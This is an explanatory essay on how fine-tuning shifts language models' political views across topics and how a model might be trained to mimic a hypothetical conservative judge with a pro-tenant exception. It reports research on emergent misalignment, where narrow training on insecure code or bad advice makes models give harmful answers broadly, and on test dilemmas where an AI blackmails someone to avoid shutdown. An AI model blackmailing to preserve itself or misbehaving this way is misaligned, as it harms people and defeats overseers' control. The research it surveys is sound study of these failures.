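The original GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58, slightly left of neutral, so a shift of 0.20 moved the average to about 0.38 or 0.78. Answers shifted less on everyday matters such as food and shopping, and barely changed on hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Three other judge models gave nearly the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 having scored models related to it.

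The music result is more surprising. The researchers used 100 casual questions, such as whether the model preferred country music or hip-hop. The right-coded answers favoured country, and the left-coded ones favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentioned politics, yet the right-coded set moved the model as far right as the economics answers had. But the answers expressed more than taste. For example, one right-coded answer made a moral judgement by recommending children's songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

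Ideology also spread from practical and human-written texts. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty workplace-advice answers that emphasised diversity moved it about 90 per cent as far left as training it on the left-leaning economics answers did. Explanatory pages from conservative think tanks moved it 0.07 to the right, and pages from progressive think tanks moved it 0.11 to the left, although some of the think-tank pages covered subjects that were also in the test.

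### What fine-tuning adds to the same examples in a prompt

Few-shot prompting might achieve the same thing without any training. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. They call the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift *amplification*.

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. It moved the model 0.21 to the right, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and 0.17 to the left, compared with 0.24. On other subjects, prompting worked mainly to the left. Averaged over the ten subjects in one set of results, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model 0.15 to the left, compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved it only 0.01 to the right, compared with 0.21 for fine-tuning,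 and on criminal justice they moved it 0.11 to the left.

Amplification was therefore about 0.04 for the left and 0.19 for the right. The most likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so a few left-leaning examples moved it easily. The prompted model had only five examples, while the fine-tuned one went through 200 examples four times, so some of the amplification may come from the amount of evidence rather than the change in weights. Even so, for someone building a model of a conservative judge such as Dolan, a handful of her sentencing opinions in the prompt may do very little to shift the model's votes on other subjects.

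### The balanced answers and other complications

The balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right on all ten subjects, although they should have left its politics unchanged. On the Political Compass Test, where negative numbers mean left-wing and libertarian, they moved the model further right than right-leaning answers did. The original model scored −8.4 on economics and −8.1 on social questions, the right-trained model scored −4.0 and −6.6, and the balanced model scored −3.5 and −5.7.

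Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-3, a smaller open model, and the same thing happened. Training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.09 to the left and right-leaning economics moved it 0.04 to the right, but balanced economics also moved it 0.06 to the right. Even scientifically accurate answers about food safety moved it 0.03 to the right. Gemma-3 started left of neutral, so training on any dry, factual prose may have brought it closer to the middle. Of Gemma-3's shifts, only the leftward one is good evidence that ideology spreads, because neutral material moved the model to the right by similar amounts.

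When the researchers added 200 ordinary questions about programming and everyday tasks to each set of 200 economics answers, the leftward shift fell by half but remained on all ten subjects. The rightward shift fell to 0.02 and remained reliable only on the environment and science. A conservative outlook acquired this way seems fragile in a model that initially leans left.

Some of the fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers, mostly to leading questions. One right-trained version attributed most of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white people to genes, a claim that the original model dismissed. The left-trained model, asked to make the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, right-wing extremity rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.28 in both the right-trained and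 balanced models. In a later run with more answers per question, the right-trained model scored 0.40, the balanced model 0.29 and the original model 0.14. Ordinary-looking training data can evidently weaken a model's resistance to extreme claims, even when the data don't lean the same way as the claims.

### Inferring the author

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training examples and adopts the rest of that person's views. Pretraining on text by millions of people would make this possible, because a model predicts text better if it infers what sort of person is writing. For example, someone who has just criticised capital taxes is more likely than average to criticise environmental regulation. Fine-tuning on 200 such answers could teach the model 200 separate points about economics, or it could make the model write like that sort of person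 in general. The general change may be easier to learn because the model can already imitate such people.

The exceptions fit this account better than they fit a simple shift along a left–right scale. In another version of the music experiment, a model trained on the opinions of a classical-music snob moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, a mix of views that a snobbish professor might hold. The right-trained economics model engaged with racial theories when a question presented them academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on pseudoscientific food advice accepted challenges to mainstream opinion from both the left and the right.

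This evidence comes from reading a selection of answers, and Graham and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found that, when asked whether to turn left or right at a fork, or to make similar choices, the right-trained model picked the right-hand side slightly more often than before, and the left-trained model picked it less often. An economist's views on taxation wouldn't explain this, but an association between the political and directional senses of "right" would. Such associations might also contribute to the political shifts.

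If the inferred-author account is correct, a model trained on Dolan's sentencing opinions would learn to write like a conservative judge. Conservative judges usually side with landlords. Dolan is an exception, but the model would treat a ruling against a landlord as evidence that someone else was writing.

### Features that political topics share

Researchers have also looked inside the models for the link between topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Chen and colleagues' six topics to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models. For each topic, they identified the neurons, or individual units of the network, whose activity differed most between the two versions. They classed neurons identified for all six topics as "general", and these made up about 4.35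 per cent of all neurons. Those identified for only some topics were "topic-specific" and made up about 0.65 per cent.

The researchers then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original model while it was writing. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved its answers to the right across the topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic. This is causal evidence that training on different subjects affects some of the same neurons. But when the researchers froze the general neurons during training, the spread to other topics fell by only about 20 per cent, so most of it must not depend on changes to those neurons.

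Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and found a single direction in that activity that separated the parties. When one tweet was picked at random from each party, their positions along this direction were in the right order about 94 per cent of the time. Tam also had the model complete 150 political sentences while pushing its activity one way or the other along the direction, which often reversed the position the model took. For example, its completion of "Medicare for All would" praised more equitable healthcare when pushed one way and warned of "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other.

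The direction only partly controlled the model's political slant. When pushed to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, but cited medical associations instead of a Democratic senator. Removing the direction made some completions neutral but left others leaning one way. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, which would leave some room for a model to hold unusual combinations of views. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found a similar pattern with prompting, where pushing models in a political direction tended to move their economic and social positions together.

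### An ideology or a stereotype of one

An ideology should connect a person's positions about as strongly as they are connected in real people. The economics models shifted about four-fifths as far on other subjects as they did on economics. The shares that Lauderdale and colleagues estimated for citizens, 1/7 for ideology and 4/7 for all stable views together, give a rough comparison. People whose stable view on one issue is a given distance to the right are therefore, on average, only

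$$\frac{1/7}{4/7} = \frac{1}{4}$$

of that distance to the right on another issue. For state legislators, whose answers were 55 per cent ideological, the fraction is at least 0.55. (The comparison assumes that every issue is equally ideological, and a judge model's scores are not the same as positions in a survey.) By this standard, the fine-tuned models are a stereotype of an ordinary citizen with right-leaning or left-leaning economic views, but might pass for a politician. Real economists can be less predictable. Graham and colleagues' instructions named Milton Friedman as an example of the right-leaning school, and Friedman argued for decades that drugs should be legal.

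The right-trained model's politics also depended on the format of the test. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, its answers were closest to the Greens' positions, as they had been before the training. A version trained on the same right-leaning arguments in a friendlier tone had moved less far to the right in open-ended answers, but its questionnaire answers were closest to the positions of the free-market FDP. The first right-trained model is also hard to call consistently conservative because it became nearly as receptive to left-wing extremism as the left-trained model, scoring 0.31 to the latter's 0.37.

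Graham and colleagues gave the models 159 choices between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, then reversed the order of the options. The left-trained model was the most consistent, changing its usual choice on 4 per cent of the questions, compared with 18 per cent for the original model and 40 per cent for the right-trained model. The right-trained model chose the left-coded answer 62 per cent of the time when it came first and 23 per cent when it came second. Its average position had moved to the right, but on many questions its choice depended more on the order of the options than on their content.

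Unmodified models give fairly stable answers when researchers reword the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues found an agreement of about 0.7 between differently worded versions of their survey, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that supported half the proposals and opposed half would need to repeat about 85 per cent of its answers to score 0.7. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing a model's internal activity directly, by adjusting selected components, shifted its political answers consistently across paraphrased prompts. The right-trained model's weakness is therefore probably not a limit on what models can do, and better training might fix it.

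Graham and colleagues didn't test whether a fine-tuned model keeps its position when someone argues with it, so this is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), which tested eight models that nobody had trained for a particular ideology. Each model role-played 20 political dilemmas, each with four stages of rising pressure, such as conflicting loyalties or an approaching vote. No model's overall lean moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. The models also committed themselves more strongly in the role-plays than when asked directly (4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1), though rewording the dilemmas made more difference in the later stages. But the pressure was to take a side, and nobody presented the models with the best case against the side they had taken.

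Judges face opposing arguments in every contested appeal. A model standing in for a conservative judge would have to read a good brief for the other side and still vote conservatively, unless the brief would have persuaded the judge herself. A developer could test this by giving the model the same two briefs in both orders and comparing its votes. The economics model trained to lean right would probably do badly, because it often preferred whichever answer came first.

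## Training in one commitment without changing the rest

Even a reliably conservative model would side with landlords, so anyone building a stand-in for Ellen Dolan still has to train in her exception for tenants. The model has to apply that exception in every new tenant case, even when the facts are unfamiliar, and leave its other decisions unchanged. If it sides with tenants only in cases that closely resemble its training examples, the commitment shows *confinement*. If it also becomes softer on debtors and defendants, the training has spread beyond tenant cases.

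### Where the commitment stops

Dolan's votes against supermarket tenants and homeowners in foreclosure show some of the limits of the commitment, but they leave other cases unclear. A barber may rent his shop and the room behind it, where he sleeps, on one commercial lease. A man may own his mobile home and rent the land under it. A couple who can't pay their mortgage may sell their house to an investor and stay on as the investor's tenants.

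Dolan would probably know what she thought of each case as soon as she read it, because what happened when she was eleven set the limits of her sympathy. If losing a home is what stayed with her, her sympathy extends to the barber. If it was a landlord's power over people who had nowhere else to go, the man with the mobile home may have the strongest claim, since he can't easily move it. Her past votes fit either explanation.

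A small calculation shows how much the examples leave open. Suppose that every tenant Dolan has sided with shares six features: the tenant rents, lives in the property, has children, owes little, faces a corporate landlord and received a defective notice. If her sympathy requires some combination of these, there are

$$2^6 - 1 = 63$$

possible combinations, and all of them fit her votes. A vote for the bank against a family who differed only in owning their home would show that renting is necessary, which leaves 32. A vote against a supermarket that matched the tenants in everything except living there and having children would leave 24. If Dolan then sided with a childless tenant, 8 would remain, and three more well-chosen cases would settle the matter.

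Six cases isn't many, but Dolan needs to have decided those particular cases consistently, and the builder needs to have thought of the right features. The list of features doesn't cover the man with the mobile home, who rents the land but owns the building, because every earlier tenant rented both. A model trained on Dolan's votes will still draw a boundary somewhere, and its location depends mostly on how the model generalises.

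### How far narrow training spreads

The most thoroughly studied example of spread is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and the models began giving harmful answers to everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on subtly bad medical advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers rose from well below 1 per cent to 52 per cent on medical questions and 20 per cent on general ones.

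The spread is uneven, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it is fairly predictable. Before training a model on a set of questions, they averaged its internal activity as it read them. They then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test questions was from that average. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This slightly overstates the relationship, because it uses whichever layer of each model gave the best result.

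A builder could use this method to predict where a sympathy for tenants would spread before training it in. But the model's distances between cases may not match Dolan's. Evictions and foreclosures share the vocabulary of arrears, notices and families, so a model may place them close together, while it might place a dispute over a mobile-home plot further away, among cases about land. The training would then affect the foreclosure, where Dolan has no sympathy, before the mobile home, where she may have a good deal. Distance also failed to predict the effect when Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random text to the end of it, though these changes could make a large difference to the answer.

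The effects of training in one commitment can spread to others without following any recognisable pattern. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B on just under 100 examples each. Every example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a reply that contained only a team's name. One copy learnt to name teams from the American South and the other, teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and asked both for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions.

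Both copies' answers changed in much the same way, with no clear partisan direction. They became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. The original model had rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, and both copies often rated it at 0. They also occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the original had almost always given 9. When Terry asked for reasons, the replies were sometimes contradictory, and one explanation for a rating of 1 was "My response should have been a 9".

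Terry suggests that the copies may have learnt to express opinions, which the original model tended to avoid, or may simply have become less coherent. Training a third copy on favourite colours would have helped to show whether the effect was specific to sport. The result also differs from that of the music experiment described earlier, in which a taste for country music moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The two experiments used different models. The music answers also included reasons, some of them moral, whereas a team's name reveals little about the person who chose it.

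Shifts like these can cancel out, so Dolan's builder might miss them with a test that reported only the model's average position between left and right.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without misbehaving in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this doesn't usually happen. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the researchers suppressed the general misbehaviour by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They found that the general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, was more efficient (it needed a smaller change to the weights) and more stable (it better survived further small changes) than the narrow one. A little more training of the narrow model without the penalty made the misbehaviour spread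 again.

A toy calculation shows how a general solution can be the cheaper one. Suppose training can adjust a model's sympathy for the weaker party in any dispute, $g$, and its sympathy for tenants in particular, $s$. The general sympathy already plays a large part in the model's answers, so each unit of it moves votes twice as far. To shift tenancy votes by one unit, training needs

$$2g + s = 1$$

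Measure the size of the change by $g^2 + s^2$. The narrow solution, with $g = 0$ and $s = 1$, has size 1. The smallest change that works is $g = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, which has size 0.2. It also moves votes on every other subject by 0.8, because the general sympathy applies there too. Fine-tuning tends to find the smaller change, since it adjusts the weights in small steps towards whatever reduces the error fastest. (The factor of two is invented, though it happens to give about as much spread as the economics training did.)

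Changing the learning schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each stage, doesn't seem to reduce the side effects of narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice under several schedules, looking for one that taught the advice equally well but caused less misbehaviour elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they tested with more questions, so most were probably noise. In most of their other experiments, models that learnt their narrow lesson better also misbehaved more elsewhere.

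The general solution may not be fully general. Li and colleagues compared the internal directions that separated harmful from harmless behaviour in models trained on different material. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. A model thus seems to learn something that applies to subjects close to its training data, rather than a single tendency to behave badly. Dolan's builder should therefore expect the effects of training to spread most in debt, foreclosure and consumer cases, where it is also hardest to tell where her commitment stops applying.

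### Penalising changes elsewhere

The usual remedy for spread is the kind of penalty that Soligo and colleagues used. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before it learns the commitment, $\theta$ the model in training and $O$ a list of cases on other subjects. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{commitment}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x \in O} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

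The term $L_{\text{commitment}}$ is small when the model votes as Dolan does in the tenancy examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\theta_0$, and is zero when they are the same. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. For Dolan, $\theta_0$ has to be a model that already has her conservative outlook. If the builder used an ordinary model that leaned left, the penalty would pull its sentencing votes back to the left.

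When the weight is too low, the model takes the cheap general solution and the sympathy spreads. When it is too high, the model hardly learns the commitment. This is easiest to calculate for a case that appears both in the tenancy examples and, by mistake, on the list of other subjects. Suppose that $\theta_0$ sides with the tenant with probability $q$, that Dolan always does, and that the case counts equally in both terms. The probability that minimises the total is then

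$$p = \frac{1 + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}$$

which is a weighted average of Dolan's vote and the old model's. If $q$ is 0.3, a weight of 0.1 gives the tenant a 94 per cent chance and a weight of 1 gives 65 per cent. At a weight of 3 the chance is 48 per cent, so the model leans towards the landlord again.

Kaczér and colleagues tested an extreme version of this overlap, because they measured the divergence on the training data itself. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B and bad medical advice. The ideal method would keep the medical column high, since that is what the training is meant to teach, and reduce the general column to zero. The last three rows show a different remedy, mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data.

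| Training | Harmful answers, medical questions | Harmful answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Bad advice, no remedy | 51.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 53.4% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| Penalty, weight 0.03 | 52.5% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 35.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Penalty, weight 0.3 | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
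| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 5% extra ordinary examples | 52.0% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| 50% extra ordinary examples | 50.8% | 0.5% | 29.6% |
| 5% extra selected examples | 52.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% |

No weight removed the spread and kept the lesson. At 0.03 the lesson was intact, but half of the spread remained. At 0.1 almost all of the spread had gone, along with nearly a third of the lesson. The penalty was also a serious obstacle when the lesson contradicted an old habit. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra in which the plus sign meant multiplication and the multiplication sign meant addition. It solved 30 per cent of the problems after ordinary training and none after training with the penalty. Siding with tenants contradicts a conservative model's habits in a similar way. (The penalty did no harm when the model learnt to answer questions in Faroese, so it doesn't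 block everything unfamiliar.)

Measuring the divergence on other subjects should work better, because the penalty then limits the spread without directly limiting the lesson. But somebody has to list those subjects, and the penalty protects only what is on the list or close to it. Foreclosures belong on Dolan's list, but the barber's lease might not. If the builder includes the lease, the penalty trains the model to rule against the barber, and if she leaves it out, the ruling depends on what the model treats as similar. To write the list, she has to decide where Dolan's sympathy ends, which she hoped the model would learn.

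### Contrasting examples, edits and documents

In these experiments, mixing in ordinary examples worked better than the penalty. It reduced the spread and barely weakened the lesson, but adding many randomly chosen examples made many of the model's answers incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues avoided most of this incoherence by selecting the examples. They trained several models to misbehave, then picked ordinary answers to which those models assigned much lower probability than a well-behaved model did. Adding such examples at a rate of 5 per cent reduced the spread by more than nine-tenths, though a larger model needed more of them.

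Dolan's builder could use this method. She would first train a crude model on the tenancy votes alone and let the sympathy spread to other cases. She would then look for the conservative votes to which this model assigned the lowest probability, probably in foreclosure and debt cases, and add them to the training set. The choice of examples matters. Graham and colleagues added ordinary questions to their economics answers, but this removed only half of the leftward shift, perhaps because a question about programming doesn't contradict a political outlook.

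The most informative cases to add are pairs that differ in only one respect but on which Dolan votes differently, such as a family evicted from a rented house and the same family losing a house they own. Each pair helps locate the boundary of her commitment. The pairs can also correct the model's old answers, whereas a penalty preserves them. Only Dolan can supply the votes, because if the builder guesses how she would treat the barber, the model will reproduce the guess.

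*Model editing* changes a small, chosen part of a network directly, usually to replace one fact with another. A fact such as which city a museum is in has a clear subject and answer, so it is obvious what to edit. Dolan's commitment has no single answer to overwrite. A targeted edit might still be possible, because, as described earlier, copying the activity of a few topic-specific neurons mainly affected a model's answers on their own topic. But edits can also backfire. Li and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with misbehaviour from a model trained on bad medical advice, which cut harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When they removed the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, harmful answers rose to 15.3 per cent. An edit that works in one model may therefore do the opposite in another, even if both started as the same model.

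The builder could also train on documents *about* Dolan that resemble the material models learn from in pretraining, such as a newspaper profile, a former clerk's recollections and a law review article on her tenancy votes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this technique at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They generated documents about the company's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and added stories about AIs that behave well. They then tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution doesn't mention these dilemmas and the stories weren't written about them.

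Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into questions and answers, and trained other models on those. The documents taught the content of the constitution better, but were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. A model trained on documents about Dolan might accurately describe her sympathy for tenants but not act on it when told to decide as her, much as GPT-4o could describe a realist judge without judging like one. Whoever writes the clerk's recollections also has to decide what the clerk remembers about the barber.

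### When the lesson stays where it was taught

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 conversations in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. Training on these only reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

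But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A model standing in for Dolan could fail in the same way. If it were trained and tested on evictions for unpaid rent, it might score very well on those cases but side with the landlord when a tenant sued over a collapsed ceiling.

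A different dataset, in which *users* faced the ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, generalised much better. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of it improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it produced the best overall result in an audit. The explanations in the answers seem to have been essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action.

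That is good advice for someone who knows the reasons. A model trained on the official reasons in Dolan's tenancy opinions would learn to insist on correct procedure. It would rule for a homeowner whose bank had sent a defective notice, where Dolan would rule for the bank, and against a tenant whose landlord had done the paperwork properly. Training on the true reasons would have the same problem as putting them in a prompt, because their wording would determine which cases they covered. Even "a landlord should not have that much power" excludes foreclosures but still covers the supermarket.

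Narrow training effects appear beyond a single dataset. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, that alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey says, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Behaviour can even depend on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of their dilemmas a name other than Claude.

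### How both failures can be real

It seems odd that training on a hundred team names can change a model's view of immigration, while 10,000 examples of good conduct fail to make its conduct good. Part of the explanation is that researchers judge the same amount of generalisation differently depending on their purpose. If training on bad medical advice makes 20 per cent of a model's general answers harmful, researchers are alarmed, even though the other 80 per cent are harmless. If training on tenancy cases made the model side with tenants in 20 per cent of the unfamiliar cases where it had previously sided with landlords, Dolan's builder would call it a failure.

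Cases can also resemble each other in subject or in form. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on the rewritten versions caused about half as much misbehaviour on general questions, on average, apparently because those questions looked like requests for advice. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, safety training improved when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. A stand-in trained on short questions about tenants might therefore speak warmly of trade unions in reply to another short question, then rule for the landlord when given two full briefs and a trial record.

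Superficial features can mislead researchers as well as models. In experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on differences in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If Dolan's tenancy opinions are shorter than her others, a model might associate some of her sympathy with short cases.

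The direction of the training probably matters too. Kaczér and colleagues point out that some of the spread in emergent misalignment may come from forgetting, because fine-tuning can weaken the good behaviour that a developer added last. Fine-tuning may therefore undo earlier training more easily than it spreads a new lesson to other behaviour. This is a particular danger for Dolan, whose stand-in might start as a left-leaning model that a builder has trained to be conservative. Training it to side with tenants would partly reverse that earlier training, and the model could lose the rest of its conservatism as well.

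### An ideology and its exception together

The studies described here trained models either to hold a whole outlook or to adopt a narrow habit when they had no particular outlook for it to contradict. None trained a model to hold both an ideology and a commitment that contradicts it. That experiment would be fairly simple to run, and it should begin with invented judges, because nobody knows exactly how far a real judge's commitment extends.

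The researchers would write an outlook for each judge, an exception to it, and a precise rule for when the exception applies. A conservative judge's exception might be to side with anyone who rents the place where they sleep, which covers the barber but not the supermarket. To settle the case of the man with the mobile home, the rule would have to specify whether renting the land is enough. The outlook and the rule would then determine the judge's votes in several thousand cases on ten subjects. The models would be trained on many of these votes but never given the rule, and the training set would leave out the hard borderline cases.

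The researchers would train four versions of the same starting model. One would learn only the outlook, including the conservative position on tenancies, and another only the exception. A third would learn both from a mixed set of votes. The fourth would learn the outlook first and then the exception, with a penalty for moving away from the outlook on other subjects. Comparing the last two would show whether it helps to teach an exception separately.

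Researchers would also need to vary the exception. Some conservative judges should be lenient in drug cases instead of tenancies, some liberal judges should favour landlords, and some conservative judges should be even harder on tenants than their outlook implies. If models learnt harshness towards tenants easily but leniency badly, the conflict with the judge's outlook would be the likely cause. If they learnt every exception about tenants badly, the difficulty would be the subject itself.

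Spread should be an average of absolute changes. If $P_j$ is the rate at which a model votes conservatively on subject $j$, and $P_j^{0}$ is the rate for the version that learnt only the outlook, then

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\left|P_j - P_j^{0}\right|$$

over the nine subjects without an exception. This would catch shifts like those in Terry's experiment, which would partly cancel out in a plain average. The researchers would report separately how often the model followed the hidden rule in ordinary cases on the tenth subject and in cases near the edge. They should test both short questions and full briefs, keep the examples equal in length, and repeat each training run, since most of Kaczér and colleagues' results come from single runs. They should also train the finished models a little further on something unrelated, to see whether the exception survives and stays narrow.

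On present evidence, the most likely result is a model that learns the exception in familiar cases, drifts to the left on debt and foreclosure, and is unreliable in borderline cases. A much better result is possible, particularly with enough contrasting pairs, but these may be hard to get for a real judge. Dolan may have decided only a few dozen tenancy appeals in her whole career, whereas a thousand consistent decisions can be generated for an invented judge in an afternoon.

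## Training on one professional's own record

Nobody can generate a thousand decisions for a real judge, so anyone training a stand-in for Ellen Dolan has to use the ones she has already made. Suppose there are 400, of which eight concern tenancies. Dolan sided with the tenant in six of those eight, and one of the two she decided for the landlord was the supermarket case. The basic procedure is to pair a description of each case with Dolan's decision, then fine-tune a model until it can predict the decision from the description. The builder has to make several choices first, and some of them affect whether the model can learn anything about tenants.

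### Preparing the record

Appeals judges usually sit in panels, so Dolan's name is on opinions she wrote, on dissents, and on unanimous decisions to which she may have given little thought. The divided cases are the most informative, because the law and the facts did not settle them for every judge, but there are few of them. Published opinions are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes because, as Posner and Saran point out, most cases settle or end without one.

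The model also needs a description of each case. A description taken from Dolan's opinion may give away the result, because she wrote the opinion after making up her mind. *The Judge Variable* gives an extreme example from France's Court of Cassation, where models predicted the outcome from the text of the ruling with 97 to 98.6 per cent accuracy. The court introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different one when it allows it, so the models may have learnt only to spot the phrase. Dolan's opinions are presumably less mechanical, but a judge who is about to rule for a tenant is more likely to mention the damp in the children's bedroom. The briefs and the lower court's judgment would be safer sources, because she read them before deciding.

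The builder should train the model on cases before a certain date and test it on cases after that date, because a stand-in will have to handle cases that haven't happened yet. Related appeals should stay on the same side of the date. If she instead sets aside a random fifth of the record for testing, the model may train on a 2024 opinion that discusses a 2019 one and then get credit for predicting the 2019 result. The test cases should also be newer than the model because, as Posner and Saran warn, its original training data may have included published cases and their outcomes.

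The latest fifth of Dolan's record contains 80 decisions, of which one or two will be about tenancies. If there are two, guessing by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time.

The last choice is whether to train a separate model for each judge or one shared model with a small personal component. Other judges' decisions can't distort a separate model of Dolan, but it has only her 400 decisions to learn from. A shared model can learn how tenancy appeals usually go from thousands of other cases, and then has to learn only how Dolan differs.

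### Learning from written reasons

Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026), in *JudgeMeNot*, trained personal models on the decisions of individual Israeli judges. They first trained each model to continue a judge's raw text, then trained it on questions and answers that other models produced from the same decisions. This method beat the others they tried on three tasks, and they report that they would not expect readers to be able to tell its output from human judges' reasoning. According to a secondary summary, PaperNotes' *JudgeMeNot*, each judge had a separate set of weights added to Gemma 3, a small open model, and the questions and answers came from about 62,000 sentences of judicial reasoning. The summary also reports that a classifier could tell two human judges apart 84 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance at telling the trained model's text from a real judge's.

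This is a good result from little data, but it mostly concerns writing. Razumenko and colleagues measured similarity of vocabulary, style and meaning. Two opinions in the same eviction case, one for the tenant and one for the landlord, could share the facts, the statute, most of the precedents and all of Dolan's favourite phrases. A model that decided for the wrong side would still score well on vocabulary and style, and might score fairly well on meaning. It would also mislead readers more than a model that wrote badly, because they would recognise Dolan's voice.

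Posner and Saran decided not to fine-tune a model for their war-crimes experiment, mainly because judges' written reasons leave out what influenced their decisions. The judges in the experiment were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy, so a model trained on published opinions would be unlikely to learn to consider it. The same goes for ideology and anything else that judges keep out of their opinions.

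That objection to training on reasons is strong but not quite complete. Opinions reveal some things that judges never state, such as the leanings that Mahari and Lera detected in a few judges' early citations. But those general leanings affect hundreds of a judge's opinions, whereas Dolan's sympathy for tenants affects eight.

The objection is much weaker against training on outcomes. Posner and Saran themselves acknowledge that fine-tuning might pick up "learned statistical associations between the case condition and the judges' decisions". A stand-in may need only that kind of association. A model trained on the facts and votes, but not the reasons, from enough appeals like those of the remorseful Horvat and the unremorseful Vuković could learn that remorse goes with reversal, even if no judge had said so.

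The model could also learn to favour Croats, since Horvat was a Croat and Vuković was a Serb, and the same votes would fit a judge with that bias. Outcomes can show that something unspoken influenced a judge, but identifying it requires varied cases. The relevant fact also has to be in the description. If Dolan's opinions omit that a tenant has nowhere else to go, a model trained on her summaries of the facts cannot connect that fact with her vote. This is another reason to use the briefs.

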